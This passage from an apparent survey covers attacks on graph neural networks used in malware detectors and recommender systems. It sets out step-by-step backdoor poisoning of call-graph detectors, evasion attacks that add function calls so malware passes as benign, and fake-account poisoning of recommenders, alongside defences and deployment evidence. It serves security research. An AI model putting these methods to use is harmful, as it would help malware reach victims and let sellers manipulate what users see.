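Some malware detectors use a very different graph. In HinDroid, from 2017, the nodes are apps and the Android functions they call. Bilot and colleagues explain that links show which functions an app calls, and which functions appear in the same block of code or belong to the same package. The detector labels individual app nodes in this large shared graph rather than classifying a whole graph. The label depends partly on the functions an app shares with other apps, so an unknown app becomes more suspect if it calls the same unusual functions as several known malicious ones. A security company can extend such a graph with the devices on which people installed an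 app and the developer who signed it.

As with news, a new app can immediately change the verdicts on other apps if they all share one graph. If each app has its own graph, a new app can change those verdicts only through retraining. If the shared graph includes devices, someone with many phones, or with software that imitates phones, could also add links.

This distinction also matters for evidence of practical use. Tencent, the Chinese technology company, reportedly used work on Android malware that Ye and colleagues published in 2019, though this is unconfirmed. That work is of the second kind, so even if Tencent did use it, that does not show that any company runs a detector based on the call graph inside a single app.

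The evidence of deployment is even weaker for call-graph detectors. Two of Zhu's co-authors worked at Wedge Networks, a security company, which suggests commercial interest but not deployment. Bilot and colleagues wrote in 2023 that GNNs were still little used in cybersecurity compared with other fields. The detectors of Feng, Zhu and Xu are research prototypes that their developers tested on stored collections of apps.

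Newer prototypes also aim to help human analysts. *A novel graph neural network-based approach for android malware detection* (2026) presents GRED, which works on function call graphs and identifies the malicious behaviour behind a verdict. An analyst who can see which functions triggered an alarm can dismiss a false alarm more quickly, so a company could use such a tool even if it made too many errors to block apps automatically.

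## Attacks on call-graph detectors and their training data

A malware author can change an app's call graph only by changing the app, which must still install, run and do its harmful work. Attackers on news detectors don't have this constraint, because a fake share cannot break the hoax it promotes. In malware, the constraint makes calls much easier to add than to remove. The clue in the torch app described earlier is sync, which connects the address book to the internet. If the developer deletes the call from sync to send, that clue disappears, but the app can no longer steal the contacts. Adding a call that never runs doesn't interfere with the theft.

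Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Black-box Adversarial Example Attack towards FCG Based Android Malware Detection*, rule out removing any function or call for this reason. They also avoid adding functions that nothing calls, because an analysis program can find unreachable code and delete it. Some other additions are impossible because many nodes in a call graph stand for functions that Android provides. An app can call these functions, but its developer cannot insert new calls into them.

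Researchers who edit stored graphs instead of programs can ignore all of these limits, so their success rates may overstate what a malware author could achieve.

### Tying a pattern of calls to a verdict

To plant a backdoor in a call-graph detector, an attacker has to make the detector associate some pattern of calls with the verdict he wants. *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2020) describes a simple way to do this for any GNN that labels whole graphs:

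1. The attacker chooses a trigger, which is a small graph with a fixed pattern of links.
2. In some of the training graphs, he picks the same number of nodes at random and replaces the links among them with the trigger's links.
3. He changes the labels of these graphs to the class he wants, such as "benign".
4. The victim trains a GNN on the altered data.
5. The attacker puts the same trigger into a new graph, and the GNN very probably assigns it the class he chose.

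The victim's training then minimises

$$\sum_{(G,y) \in D} \ell\big(f_\theta(G),\, y\big) \;+\; \sum_{G \in P} \ell\big(f_\theta(G \oplus t),\, y_{\text{target}}\big)$$

where $D$ holds the untouched graphs with their labels, $P$ holds the graphs that the attacker altered, $G \oplus t$ is a graph with the trigger in it, and $\ell$ is the error on one graph. The altered graphs may have little in common except the trigger. The easiest way to reduce the second sum is therefore to learn that the trigger means "benign", which costs almost nothing in the first sum if the pattern is rare in ordinary apps.

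App size may matter less than one would expect. Zhu and colleagues' detector adds up the representations of all an app's functions, so a trigger can shift the total by about the same amount in a small app as in a large one. For example, if a malicious app has a total of 3, the detector gives it a 0.95 probability of being malware. If the model has learned to subtract 5 for the trigger, the total falls to −2 and the probability to 0.12. A detector that averages over functions would dilute the trigger in a large app.

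Step 2 ignores the limits on real programs. Replacing links can delete calls that the app needs, though this would rarely happen in a large graph. The malicious apps that Zhu and colleagues studied averaged 9,590 functions, and if each function called three others, the chance of any call between five randomly chosen functions would be about 0.6%. The calls that the trigger adds are a bigger obstacle, because some of the five nodes may be Android's own functions, which the attacker can't edit. An attacker could avoid both problems by building the trigger entirely from functions they had written.

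The attacker would still need to control the labels for step 3. Call-graph datasets usually take their labels from antivirus engines, so the attacker would have to break into the stored data or get the engines to label malware as benign.

Xi, Pang and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Backdoor*, get around this by giving the attacker control of training. In their attack, GTA, the attacker trains a backdoored GNN and passes it on to victims, who adapt it to their own task. The attacker doesn't need to know how the victims will fine-tune it or what classifier they will attach to it. According to the survey *Graph Neural Backdoor* (2024), GTA also differs from the earlier attack by using a second model to generate a trigger tailored to each graph, so defenders have no single fixed pattern to search for.

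Xi and colleagues found GTA effective on benchmark datasets, which include call graphs of malware. A tailored trigger could suit malware well, since every app has different places where its developer can add a call. But the generator would have to add calls only in those places, and the resulting program would have to run. A security company that trains its own detector from scratch is safe from this particular attack, while one that starts from a model someone else has published could be exposed even if every app and label in its own collection were sound.

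### Backdoors without control of the labels

Several backdoor studies on malware classifiers that do not use graphs assume a much weaker attacker, who only needs security companies to keep collecting files from public sources such as VirusTotal to retrain their detectors. The attacker writes harmless programs that contain the trigger and submits them to these sources. Antivirus engines correctly label the programs benign, so this is called clean-label poisoning. If the retrained detector learns to associate the trigger with harmless software, the attacker can add the trigger to malware to help it evade detection.

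Correct labels make the trigger harder to learn. A model can already recognise a harmless torch app as benign from its other features, so the trigger adds little information. In the 2020 attack, a mislabelled app looks malicious apart from the trigger, so only the trigger points to its benign label.

One clean-label attack, designed to protect a single piece of malware, always got it past the detector once poisoned benign files made up a large enough share of the training set, which was 7.5% on average and less than 4% in the best case. In a training set the size of Better Call Graphs, which has 10,057 apps, 7.5% would be about 750 apps. Each would need a different call graph to pass a duplicate filter like the one Hossain and colleagues used. They discarded most of the files they had downloaded, so the attacker would also have to upload far more than 750 apps. An attacker who could predict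 which apps a company would select could upload fewer.

A backdoor can be detected even when the poisoned training data has realistic labels. Researchers found that an existing method for inspecting trained models could identify an earlier backdoor in Android malware classifiers. They then designed a stealthier backdoor and examined how much stealth it lost when built into actual malware.

Xu and Picek's clean-label backdoor attack on GNNs, mentioned earlier, might also work on call graphs, with an unusual pattern of calls as the trigger. The attacker would fully control the harmless apps that contained the trigger, but not which of them the company chose for training.

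### The altered ransomware on VirusTotal

Someone has already flooded a public malware collection with altered files. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the case under "Ingest Poisoning". The entry comes from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE.

Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusually high number of reports of one family of ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Many samples had arrived through VirusTotal within a short time. The text strings in the samples were equivalent, their code was 74 to 98% similar, and they all had the same compile time. The researchers found that someone had used an automatic code-rewriting tool to turn one file into many variants.

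AVID describes the variants as not always executable, while *added VirusTotal case-study*, an early version of MITRE's record, says that most would not run. Several antivirus vendors still began to label the variants as members of the ransomware family. The early record concludes that the variants "poisoned the dataset" that machine-learning models use to identify and classify this family.

The observations don't fully support that conclusion. AVID's entry does not name a model trained on the files, give error rates from before and after the flood, or identify the uploader or a motive. Someone testing a code-rewriting tool could have left the same traces as someone trying to corrupt a detector.

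The case shows that an outsider can create many files that engines label predictably, and that the labels can be wrong in the sense that a file that cannot run cannot lock anyone's data. But all the variants came from real ransomware and engines labeled them as malware, so a model trained on them would not learn to treat ransomware as harmless. It might give too much weight to one file's peculiarities, and perhaps flag legitimate programs that share some of that file's code.

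The flood of variants could have affected a call-graph detector even less. Rewriting the instructions inside a function often leaves its calls unchanged, so a filter like Hossain and colleagues' might have reduced thousands of variants to one graph, depending on how the tool rewrote the file.

### Getting malware past a trained detector

Far more of the published work concerns evasion, and some of it uses real programs. BagAmmo, an attack by Li and colleagues, modifies an Android app by adding function calls that never run. The attacker can submit versions of the app to the detector and see whether it labels each one benign or malicious, but can't see its scores and doesn't know its design.

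The attacker also doesn't know what a node in the detector's call graph represents. It can be a single function, but many detectors save computation by merging all the functions in a class, a package (a group of related classes) or a "family" of packages. BagAmmo therefore searches under several of these assumptions at once. It uses a surrogate model trained on the detector's outputs to help choose which version of the malware to submit next, and the search gradually favours the assumption that fits those outputs.

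Li and colleagues tested the BagAmmo attack on more than 44,000 apps and 32 detectors. It succeeded on an average of over 99.9% of the malware and took about 7 to 19 rounds of interaction with each detector. Its success rate was also 100% when detectors trained on apps up to a given year faced malware from the following year, although those detectors had accuracies of 93 to 95%.

Only two of the 32 detectors were GNNs, however. The other 30 combined two older ways of summarising a call graph with five standard classifiers at three levels of detail. Both GCNs failed on all the malware, but the attacker had to add more calls to deceive one of them than for any other detector:

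| Detector | Nodes stand for | Malware that evaded it | Added calls, as a share of all calls | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | families | 100% | 20.5% | 11.6 |
| GCN | packages | 100% | 10.4% | 17.3 |
| MaMaDroid with a random forest | families | 100% | 2.1% | 8.7 |
| MaMaDroid with a random forest | packages | 100% | 4.9% | 13.6 |

MaMaDroid, one of the two older methods, sorts everything an app calls into 11 families or 340 packages. None of the 32 detectors kept every function as a separate node, unlike those of Zhu and Feng. BagAmmo's results therefore show that merging functions offers no protection, but they are weaker evidence about GNNs that work on thousands of individual functions with detailed features.

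To check that the malware still worked, Li and colleagues ran 50 altered apps and their originals on a simulated phone. Each pair behaved the same, and according to their logs, none of the added calls ran. The sample is small, but the attack at least produces apps rather than just edited graphs.

VGAE-MalGAN, another attack on GNN-based Android detectors, uses a generative model to add nodes and links to the graphs. Its developers found that it lowered detection rates and that retraining on the altered graphs made detectors more resistant to it.

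### Adding functions to Windows malware

*PhantomCall* (2026) moves the attack to Windows programs and adds functions that do run but don't affect the rest of the program. Unlike Li and colleagues' attacker, its attacker has the advantage of seeing the detector's score for each version, not just the verdict.

The tests cover three detectors. MalConv reads a file's raw bytes, MalGraph is a GNN that uses both the call graph and the order of instructions inside functions, and SAFE+GNN uses the call graph alone. The experimenters trained SAFE+GNN on programs from 2024 and attacked all three detectors with malware collected in 2025. In the results below, each detector's threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 1% of benign programs.

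| | MalConv | MalGraph | SAFE+GNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware that evaded the detector | 99.4% | 94.3% | 85.0% |
| Same attack without added functions | 98.4% | 84.1% | 0.1% |
| Evading samples that kept their behaviour | 87.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| Malware that evaded it after fine-tuning | 81.0% | 82.7% | 26.3% |

The second row shows how much the attack depends on changing the call graph. Without the added functions, the attack still changes the code around existing calls, which is enough to evade MalConv and usually MalGraph, but it never evades SAFE+GNN. MalGuise, an earlier attack that also changes code without adding functions, succeeded on only 0.9% of the malware against SAFE+GNN.

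SAFE+GNN averages the representations of all a program's functions, so each added function shifts the average only slightly. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions with a mean suspicion score of 0.7, and the detector flags any program above 0.5. Adding three functions with a score of 0.1 lowers the mean only to 0.698, and the attacker would need to add 500 to reach 0.5. The measured results follow this pattern. With one to three new functions at each altered place in the program, 3.8% of the malware evaded SAFE+GNN, and with a few thousand at each place, 84.2% did. The programs grew by a median of about 16% in the tests in the table. One to three functions were enough against the other two detectors, and most of the malware needed a change in only one place.

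For the third row, the experimenters ran original and altered programs in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and compared the Windows functions each called. Malware can behave differently from one run to the next, so they ran each original twice to see how much variation to allow. Across all settings, 147 of 1,706 altered programs failed the comparison. If those samples are typical, about 82% of the malware both evaded SAFE+GNN and kept working, which is slightly below the headline 85% and far above what the earlier attacks achieved on the same detector.

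### When an evasive app becomes training data

An app that evades a detector does not change the detector's parameters. It poisons the training data only if the company later collects it, labels it benign and retrains the detector on it.

Getting an altered app collected is the easiest of these steps, because AndroZoo automatically copies apps from public stores. Getting it labeled benign is harder, because an attack such as BagAmmo is tuned to a single detector, whereas Hossain and colleagues label an app benign only if none of VirusTotal's roughly 70 engines flags it. If an altered app had a 90% chance of evading each engine, and the engines made mistakes independently, it would have a 0.06% chance of evading all 70. Real engines resemble one another, so the true figure is probably much higher, but evading one detector clearly isn't enough. If only one engine flags the app, it counts as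 neither malware nor benign and is left out of the data, so it does no harm.

This protection disappears if a company labels new apps with its own detector. Any malware the detector misses then enters the next training set as benign, as with the platform that treated every unflagged post as real. A company can reduce the risk by waiting a few weeks and scanning its files again before training, which allows time for the engines to be updated for new malware. But the delay means its detector is trained without the newest examples.

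The effect of training a detector on mislabelled apps depends on how the attacker altered them. If many of the apps contain the same distinctive addition, that addition could work as a trigger, and the attacker would have planted a backdoor unintentionally. BagAmmo is poorly suited to this because it draws the extra calls from each app's own functions so that the additions differ from app to app. The functions in the Windows attack have more in common. Nobody appears to have measured how either attack affects a detector retrained with wrong labels.

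The same files help the defender when they are labeled correctly. *PhantomCall* reports fine-tuning each detector on 300 altered malware samples and 300 benign programs (last row of the table). The attack's success against SAFE+GNN fell by almost 59 percentage points. MalConv and MalGraph improved much less, although the attacker then had to alter two to three times as many places in a program and needed several times longer to produce each evasive version. A company that catches some evasive malware through other means can therefore fine-tune its detector on it to make the attack harder.

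### Defences for call graphs

Simple rules can catch some attacks of this kind. In *PhantomCall*, a rule that checks for a trace the attack leaves in the file's structure flagged every altered program, but also 9.5% of benign ones. A narrower rule caught 99.9% of altered programs with 0.1% false alarms, but a small change to the attack cut its detection rate to 10.5%.

With this change, however, only 50.7% of the malware evaded SAFE+GNN at the 1% threshold, down from 85%. Using the narrow rule together with the detector would thus force the attacker either to risk being caught by the rule or to make the change and evade the detector less often, even though neither defence stops him alone. Li and colleagues also considered a rule against BagAmmo that counts a kind of code block the attack adds. They doubted it would work because the attack adds relatively few of these blocks, making it hard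 to find a threshold that suits all apps.

MaskDroid, an Android malware detector, is designed to withstand altered graphs without training on examples of attacks. During training, it hides most of the nodes in an app's graph, and the GNN must both reconstruct the whole graph from the remaining nodes and classify the app. The idea is that a model that can recover an app's overall structure from fragments will depend less on any particular set of calls, so adding a modest number of calls should change its classification less often. Hiding nodes only partly resembles the attacks above, which only add nodes and calls. The method also doesn't correct labels, so mislabelled apps in the training data can still cause errors.

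Another way to limit the damage is to weaken the connections in the graph between parts of an app that do different jobs. Message passing then carries the effect of an added call less far, and the app's final vector changes less. This should help most against attacks that link existing functions. It does less against attacks that add many new functions if the detector averages over all functions equally. *PhantomCall* suggests that a readout that learns to give suspicious functions more weight might be harder to attack this way, but leaves attacks on such detectors to future work.

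Backdoors need different defences because the detector behaves normally until the trigger appears. *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* (2024) reviews several of these defences and finds mixed success. One keeps a random 10% of each graph's structure during training, so that few triggers remain intact. With this defence, an attack called TRAP still had high success rates on most datasets, and accuracy on clean graphs dropped significantly.

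Other defences look for the trigger itself. One proposed score is based on the assumption that a trigger influences the model's prediction more than the most important part of a clean graph does. This assumption is doubtful for malware. In the torch app, a few functions around sync determine the verdict, so an ordinary malicious app could look as if it contained a trigger. A company could still use the score to pick training apps for an analyst to inspect, provided it produced few enough alarms. The company could also restrict the search to apps labelled benign, because a trigger that protects malware would have to be in those apps.

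Running the apps avoids some of these problems. Li and colleagues acknowledge that BagAmmo does not work against analysis of an app's behaviour, because the added calls never run and the flow of information through the app stays the same. The altered Windows programs also mostly called the same Windows functions as before, so a detector that monitors those calls should be hard to deceive. But it would still be slow and capture only part of what an app can do.

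## PinSage and graph-based recommendation

The evidence that GNNs run in live services is much stronger for recommendation than for fake-news or malware detection. The best-known case is PinSage, which suggests images to Pinterest users. Ying, He and colleagues (2018) report in *Graph Convolutional Neural Networks for Web-Scale Recommender Systems* that they deployed it at Pinterest, where most of them worked.

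Pinterest's users save pins, which are images with some text that lead to a web page, and sort them into themed collections called boards. PinSage's graph had 2 billion pins, 1 billion boards and 18 billion links, each connecting a board to a pin it contains. Users affect this graph only through the boards they make and are not nodes in it.

### How PinSage represents a pin

PinSage starts with 4,352 numbers that describe a pin's image and text, plus the logarithm of the pin's number of links. The pin's full neighbourhood is too large to use, because a popular pin is on many boards and each board leads to more pins. PinSage therefore takes short random walks from the pin along the links between pins and boards. It counts how often the walks visit each node and keeps the most visited nodes, 50 in the best version, as the pin's neighbours.

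One round of message passing then computes

$$n_u = \sum_{v \in N(u)} \alpha_v\, \mathrm{ReLU}(Q h_v + q), \qquad h_u' = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W[h_u, n_u] + w\big)$$

where $h_u$ is the current vector of pin $u$, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and training sets $Q$, $q$, $W$ and $w$. The weight $\alpha_v$ is neighbour $v$'s share of the visits. If the walks from a picture of a fern visited a cactus 60 times, a flowerpot 30 times and a bookshelf 10 times, the weights would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. PinSage scales the new vector to length 1 and does a second round with its own parameters. A small network then turns the result into the pin's final vector of 1,024 numbers.

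PinSage learns from pairs of pins $(q, i)$ where a user interacted with $i$ immediately after $q$. Ying and colleagues used 1.2 billion such pairs. For each pair, the loss compares $i$ with an unrelated pin $n$:

$$\max\{0,\; z_q \cdot z_n - z_q \cdot z_i + m\}$$

The dot product of two final vectors, such as $z_q \cdot z_i$, measures their similarity, and $m$ is the margin by which the related pair's similarity should exceed the unrelated pair's. Suppose $m$ is 0.1 and the related pins have a similarity of 0.8. An unrelated pin with a similarity of 0.2 to $q$ gives a loss of zero, so the model learns nothing from it, while one with a similarity of 0.75 gives a loss of 0.05. A pin chosen at random from two billion nearly always gives a loss of zero, so the researchers added harder examples from the pins that rank between 2,000th and 5,000th in closeness to $q$ on the graph.

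After training, PinSage computes vectors for all pins, including those it never trained on, and stores them in a database. To recommend related pins, Pinterest looks up the pins whose vectors are nearest to the vector of the pin on the screen. For the home feed, it looks up pins close to one the user recently saved. Ranking models can also take the vectors as inputs.

### Offline and live results

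For an offline test, Ying and colleagues held back some of the $(q, i)$ pairs. They measured the hit rate, which is the share of these pairs for which $i$ was among the 500 pins nearest to $q$ in a sample of 5 million.

| Method | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| Text only | 14% |
| Image only | 17% |
| Image and text | 27% |
| GNN with a plain mean over neighbours | 46% |
| PinSage | 67% |

The last two rows differ only in the weighting by visits, so the choice of weights matters a lot. But the comparison may overstate PinSage's advantage over the methods that use no graph. The pairs came from a period when Pinterest's existing recommender, Pixie, determined which pins people saw. Pixie also uses random walks on the graph of pins and boards, so pins that are close on the graph were more likely to become test pairs.

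In a separate study, people saw a pin with one recommendation from each of two systems and chose the one more closely related to the pin. They chose PinSage's recommendation over Pixie's in 32.5% of comparisons and Pixie's in 19.6%, and most of the rest were draws.

The live tests are harder to interpret. Ying and colleagues claim in their introduction that PinSage improved user engagement by 30 to 100%, but in their section on the tests they report that users saved 10 to 30% more of the recommended pins. The second claim is more specific and probably safer. It compares PinSage with recommendations based on images or text, so it doesn't show how much better PinSage was than Pixie in live use.

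### LightGCN, the simpler model in attack research

Academic researchers rarely have access to a graph like Pinterest's, and much of their work on attacks uses a simpler model, LightGCN. In *LightGCN*, He, Li and colleagues (2020) removed the learned matrices and non-linear steps from an earlier GNN recommender, NGCF, and found that it became more accurate. They argue that those steps help when nodes have rich features, such as the text of an article. In LightGCN's data, each user or item has only an ID number, so the model learns only from the links.

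LightGCN works on a user–item graph. It gives every user $u$ and item $i$ a starting vector, $e_u^{(0)}$ or $e_i^{(0)}$, and updates them with

$$e_u^{(k+1)} = \sum_{i \in N_u} \frac{e_i^{(k)}}{\sqrt{|N_u|}\sqrt{|N_i|}}, \qquad e_i^{(k+1)} = \sum_{u \in N_i} \frac{e_u^{(k)}}{\sqrt{|N_i|}\sqrt{|N_u|}}$$

where $|N_u|$ is the number of items linked to the user and $|N_i|$ is the number of users linked to the item. After $K$ rounds it averages all the versions of each vector, including the first, and scores a possible recommendation by a dot product:

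$$e_u = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K} e_u^{(k)}, \qquad \hat{y}_{ui} = e_u \cdot e_i$$

Take three users and three items. Dana has saved a lamp and a rug, Emil has saved the rug and a chair, and Fay has saved only the chair. Dana, Emil, the rug and the chair each have two links, while Fay and the lamp have one. A message between two nodes with two links each has weight $1/\sqrt{2 \times 2} = 0.5$, and a message between a node with two links and a node with one has weight $1/\sqrt{2 \times 1} \approx 0.71$. With made-up starting vectors, one round gives:

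| Node | Start | Calculation | After one round | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | (1, 0) | 0.71 × lamp + 0.5 × rug | (1.21, 0) | (1.10, 0) |
| Emil | (0, 1) | 0.5 × rug + 0.5 × chair | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| Fay | (0, 1) | 0.71 × chair | (0, 0.71) | (0, 0.85) |
| Lamp | (1, 0) | 0.71 × Dana | (0.71, 0) | (0.85, 0) |
| Rug | (1, 0) | 0.5 × Dana + 0.5 × Emil | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.25) |
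| Chair | (0, 1) | 0.5 × Emil + 0.71 × Fay | (0, 1.21) | (0, 1.10) |

Fay's score starts at 0 for both the lamp and the rug. After the round, it is still 0 for the lamp but 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 0.21 for the rug, so LightGCN would recommend the rug. The rug's score rose because Emil, whose starting vector is the same as Fay's, had saved it.

In a second round, Emil's starting vector also reaches Fay directly, through the chair they both saved. He and colleagues show that the influence of one user $v$ on another user $u$ in that round is

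$$c_{v \to u} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|N_u|}\sqrt{|N_v|}} \sum_{i \in N_u \cap N_v} \frac{1}{|N_i|}$$

For Emil and Fay, this is about 0.35. If 100 people had saved the chair, it would be only 0.007. As in a GCN, an account with few links has more influence per link, and a new account can increase that influence by saving unpopular items.

Training adjusts only the starting vectors, to raise each user's scores for saved items above their scores for unsaved ones. Every link is therefore used both to pass messages and as a positive training example.

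Xiangnan He and colleagues tested LightGCN on three stored datasets. On check-ins from the social network Gowalla, LightGCN's top 20 recommendations for each user included 18.3% of the places held back for testing, compared with 15.7% for NGCF. *LightGCN: Evaluated and Enhanced* (Kapralova, Pantea and Blahovici, 2023) reproduced the original findings. The largest of the three datasets, which covers Amazon book purchases and ratings, has about 3 million links, roughly one six-thousandth as many as PinSage's graph.

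### Live services in 2025 and 2026

Engineers at several companies have since described newer systems. The companies measured all the gains below themselves, mostly in A/B tests, in which some users get the new system and others keep the old one. Outsiders cannot repeat these tests, and companies have little reason to report failed launches.

*OmniSage* (Badrinath, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes PinSage's direct successor, whose vectors replaced PinSage's at Pinterest. The successor's graph has 5.6 billion nodes and 63.5 billion links, even after Pinterest thins out the links of popular nodes (a pin with 1,000 links keeps about 380). Pinterest rebuilds the graph and recomputes the vectors every day. It uses them for both retrieval, which picks a shortlist of candidates, and ranking, which orders it. In three tests, replacing PinSage's pin vectors raised saves across the site by 0.39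 to 0.92%. Badrinath and colleagues put the overall gain from five applications, two of which use vectors for boards, at about 2.5%.

The graph is only part of the reason for this. In an offline test of home-feed ranking, OmniSage was no better than PinSage when its engineers trained it only on pairs of related pins and boards. It did better when they also trained it on the pins' content and on sequences of users' actions.

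Snap uses GNNs mainly to suggest friends on Snapchat. *GiGL* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first launch, which computed new vectors for all users daily, raised three business metrics by 7 to 11.6%. Retrieval with these vectors has become the largest source of candidates for friend suggestions. Snap has also used GNNs to recommend short videos, with gains of 0.35 to 3.17% on measures such as viewing time. It reuses the vectors from friend suggestions to detect abusive accounts, so tampering with the friend graph could also affect that detection.

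VK, a Russian social network, has a graph of 194 million users and 28 billion links. *Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* (Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov, 2026) reports that a GNN led VK users to add 16% more friends from suggestions. *Large Scalable Cross-Domain Graph Neural Networks for Personalized Notification at LinkedIn* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports that a GNN that helps to choose notifications raised LinkedIn's weekly active users by 0.10% and the click rate by 0.62%. *LinkSAGE* (2024) describes an earlier LinkedIn system that passes what a GNN has learned about members and jobs to existing ranking models.

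### How quickly new actions take effect

A new link can change recommendations in two ways. When a company recomputes the stored vectors, the link changes them even if the model's parameters stay the same. When the company retrains the model, the link can also change the parameters, and so affect vectors elsewhere in the graph. Ying and colleagues trained PinSage on a random fifth of the boards but computed vectors from the whole graph, so a link planted on one board would probably be left out of training and still affect the recommendations.

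Model retraining and vector updates can both happen often. *ATLAS* (2026), a paper on running large GNNs, describes daily or weekly retraining as common. VK periodically retrains its model from scratch and recomputes the vectors of many active users. *Towards Practical Large-scale Dynamical Heterogeneous Graph Embedding* (2025) describes an advertising platform where the company fully retrained the model every day and tested hourly updates for new or changed nodes.

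Meta has one of the fastest schedules for updating its graph and model. According to *RankGraph-2* (2026), the company builds a graph from the past 24 hours of users' activity, rebuilds it every three hours and trains the model continuously. A user's action affects the vectors about two hours later, so Meta has little time to remove false activity before the model uses it. But a false link drops out of the graph after a day, so an attacker would have to keep adding new ones. The model's parameters may still retain some of the effect after a link is gone.

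### User actions supply both links and labels

In all these systems, users' behaviour creates the graph and also supplies the examples of good recommendations:

| System | What creates a link | What counts as a good recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| PinSage | someone puts a pin on a board | a user interacts with one pin right after another |
| OmniSage | someone puts a pin on a board, or saves or clicks a related pin | pins and boards that are close on the graph or that users engage with together, and the next pins in a user's history |
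| LightGCN | a user interacts with an item | the same interaction |
| Snapchat friend suggestions | two users interact | two users become friends in the following days |
| VK friend suggestions | two users become friends | a user adds a suggested person |

The Snapchat row describes a later version of the system. Zhao and colleagues first linked users who were friends, but found that recent contact better predicted whom people would add next. VK also learns from suggestions that users ignored or hid, which it treats as bad ones.

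These signals differ in how easily one person can produce them. Anyone can put someone else's pin on a board without asking permission. If the pin is on four other boards, a random walk from it has a one-in-five chance of going to the new board first, and if it is on 10,000, the chance is about one in 10,000. A friendship on VK needs both people's agreement, so an attacker must persuade a real user or control both accounts. VK also trains only on suggestions it has shown, so a fake account cannot supply a training example until an earlier stage of the system has suggested it to someone or suggested someone to it.

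A recommender has no equivalent of a fact-checker's rating or an antivirus verdict. A fact-checker can establish that a story is false without consulting its readers, but whether a user would like a pin depends on the user, and the best evidence is usually what the user does. Companies therefore treat saves and clicks as evidence of real preferences. Human judges can say whether two pins are related, as they did in the study of PinSage, but they can't say which of a thousand related pins a particular user wants to see. A company can also search for fake accounts, but this doesn't show whether each save reflects a real preference.

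The same behaviour also supplies the test data. If false saves enter both the training pairs and the held-back pairs, a model that reproduces them gets a better hit rate. Malware researchers have the same problem when one set of antivirus engines labels both their training and test apps, except that here whoever makes the false saves can write the label directly.

### Other inputs and later stages

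In LightGCN experiments, the dot product alone determines the recommendations, but in a live service the GNN is one part of a longer process. VK, for example, first collects candidates using counts of users' activity, friends in common and other learned models. It then feeds the GNN's score and other information into a separate ranking model built from many small decision trees. Even a large change in the GNN's score may therefore move a suggestion only slightly.

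Content also limits the influence of links. A false link can mislead the model about a pin, but it doesn't change the pin's image, which the model also uses. In an offline test on pairs of related pins and boards, OmniSage put the right answer in its top 10 for 61% of pairs when it used the graph and 44% when it didn't.

Companies also run other recommenders alongside their GNNs. *LLM-Based Generative Retrieval for Snapchat Content Recommendation* (2026) describes a system Snapchat has launched for its short videos, in which a language model generates the candidates. Pinterest has PinCLIP, which represents pins by their images and text. According to *Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), PinCLIP also learns from users' actions, because it is trained to give similar vectors to pins that people saved to the same board. False saves could therefore mislead it without any message passing.

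The later stages are not independent checks either. VK trains its ranking model on the same kind of responses to suggestions as its GNN, and Pinterest uses OmniSage's vectors in both retrieval and ranking. If false activity moves a pin's vector close to those of popular pins, the pin can reach the shortlist more often and rank higher once it is there.

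## Fake accounts used against graph-based recommenders

A seller who attacks a recommender usually wants to promote an item, so that it appears in more people's recommendations, or to demote a competitor's. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) also describe attackers who want to make all the recommendations worse, such as a competing platform that hopes to drive users away, in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*.

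An attacker can poison a recommender with ordinary clicks and ratings, because recommenders train directly on what users do. Poisoning is therefore the main published attack on recommenders, and it is often called a "shilling attack". To test one, researchers add fake accounts to a dataset, train the recommender on the enlarged data, and count how many real users now see the target item.

Most of the experiments test promotion. A recommendation list has a fixed length, so an attacker can also demote an item by promoting others until they push it off the list. Giving the item one-star ratings may not work as well, because every link between a user and an item counts as a sign of interest in LightGCN, and a graph that links users to everything they have rated includes one-star ratings.

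### Recommendation by random walk

*Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic study of such attacks on graphs. The system they attacked recommends items by taking random walks on a user–item graph, much as PinSage does to choose a pin's neighbours. It has no learned parameters and is not a GNN. Fang and colleagues report that eBay and Huawei's app store had used graph-based recommenders.

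The walk starts at the user who needs recommendations and moves from node to node along the links, preferring links with higher ratings. At each step it jumps back to the user with probability $\alpha$. The share of time that it spends at each node in the long run, $p_u$, satisfies

$$p_u = (1-\alpha)\, Q\, p_u + \alpha\, e_u$$

where $Q$ holds the probabilities of moving between nodes and $e_u$ is a list with a 1 for user $u$ and 0 for every other node. The system recommends the $N$ items with the largest shares among those the user has not rated.

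Suppose Grace has rated only a kettle, which has four raters including her. An attacker wants to promote a toaster that none of the four has rated. He opens an account and rates both the kettle and the toaster. If all ratings are equal and the walk never jumps back, it goes from Grace to the kettle with certainty, from the kettle to the fake account with probability 1/5, and from there to the toaster with probability 1/2:

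$$1 \times \tfrac{1}{5} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.10$$

Before the attack, no three-step path led from Grace to the toaster. With a jump-back probability of 0.3, the walk takes all three steps without jumping back 34% of the time, which lowers the figure to about 0.03.

The attacker has to compromise in choosing what else to rate. If 99 people had already rated the kettle, the path would exist for all of them, but its probability would be only 0.005. Each additional item that the fake account rates could bring in more users, but it also makes the walk less likely to go from the fake account to the toaster. If the account rates the toaster and ten other items, that last step has a probability of 1/11 instead of 1/2.

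Because this recommender has no parameters, the poisoned data is only in the graph. If the operator deletes the fake account, Grace's next recommendations are the same as if the account had never existed. A trained model may keep some of the effect until the operator retrains it.

### Choosing what the fake accounts rate

In the main tests, Fang and colleagues' attacker knows the algorithm, its jump-back probability and everyone's ratings, which they say are usually public. He can add $m$ accounts, and each rates the target and at most $n$ other items, called fillers. He wants to maximise the hit ratio, the share of real users who get the target among their top $N$ recommendations. Finding the best set of ratings exactly would take far too long, so he approximates:

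1. He adds one account at a time and leaves the earlier ones as they are.
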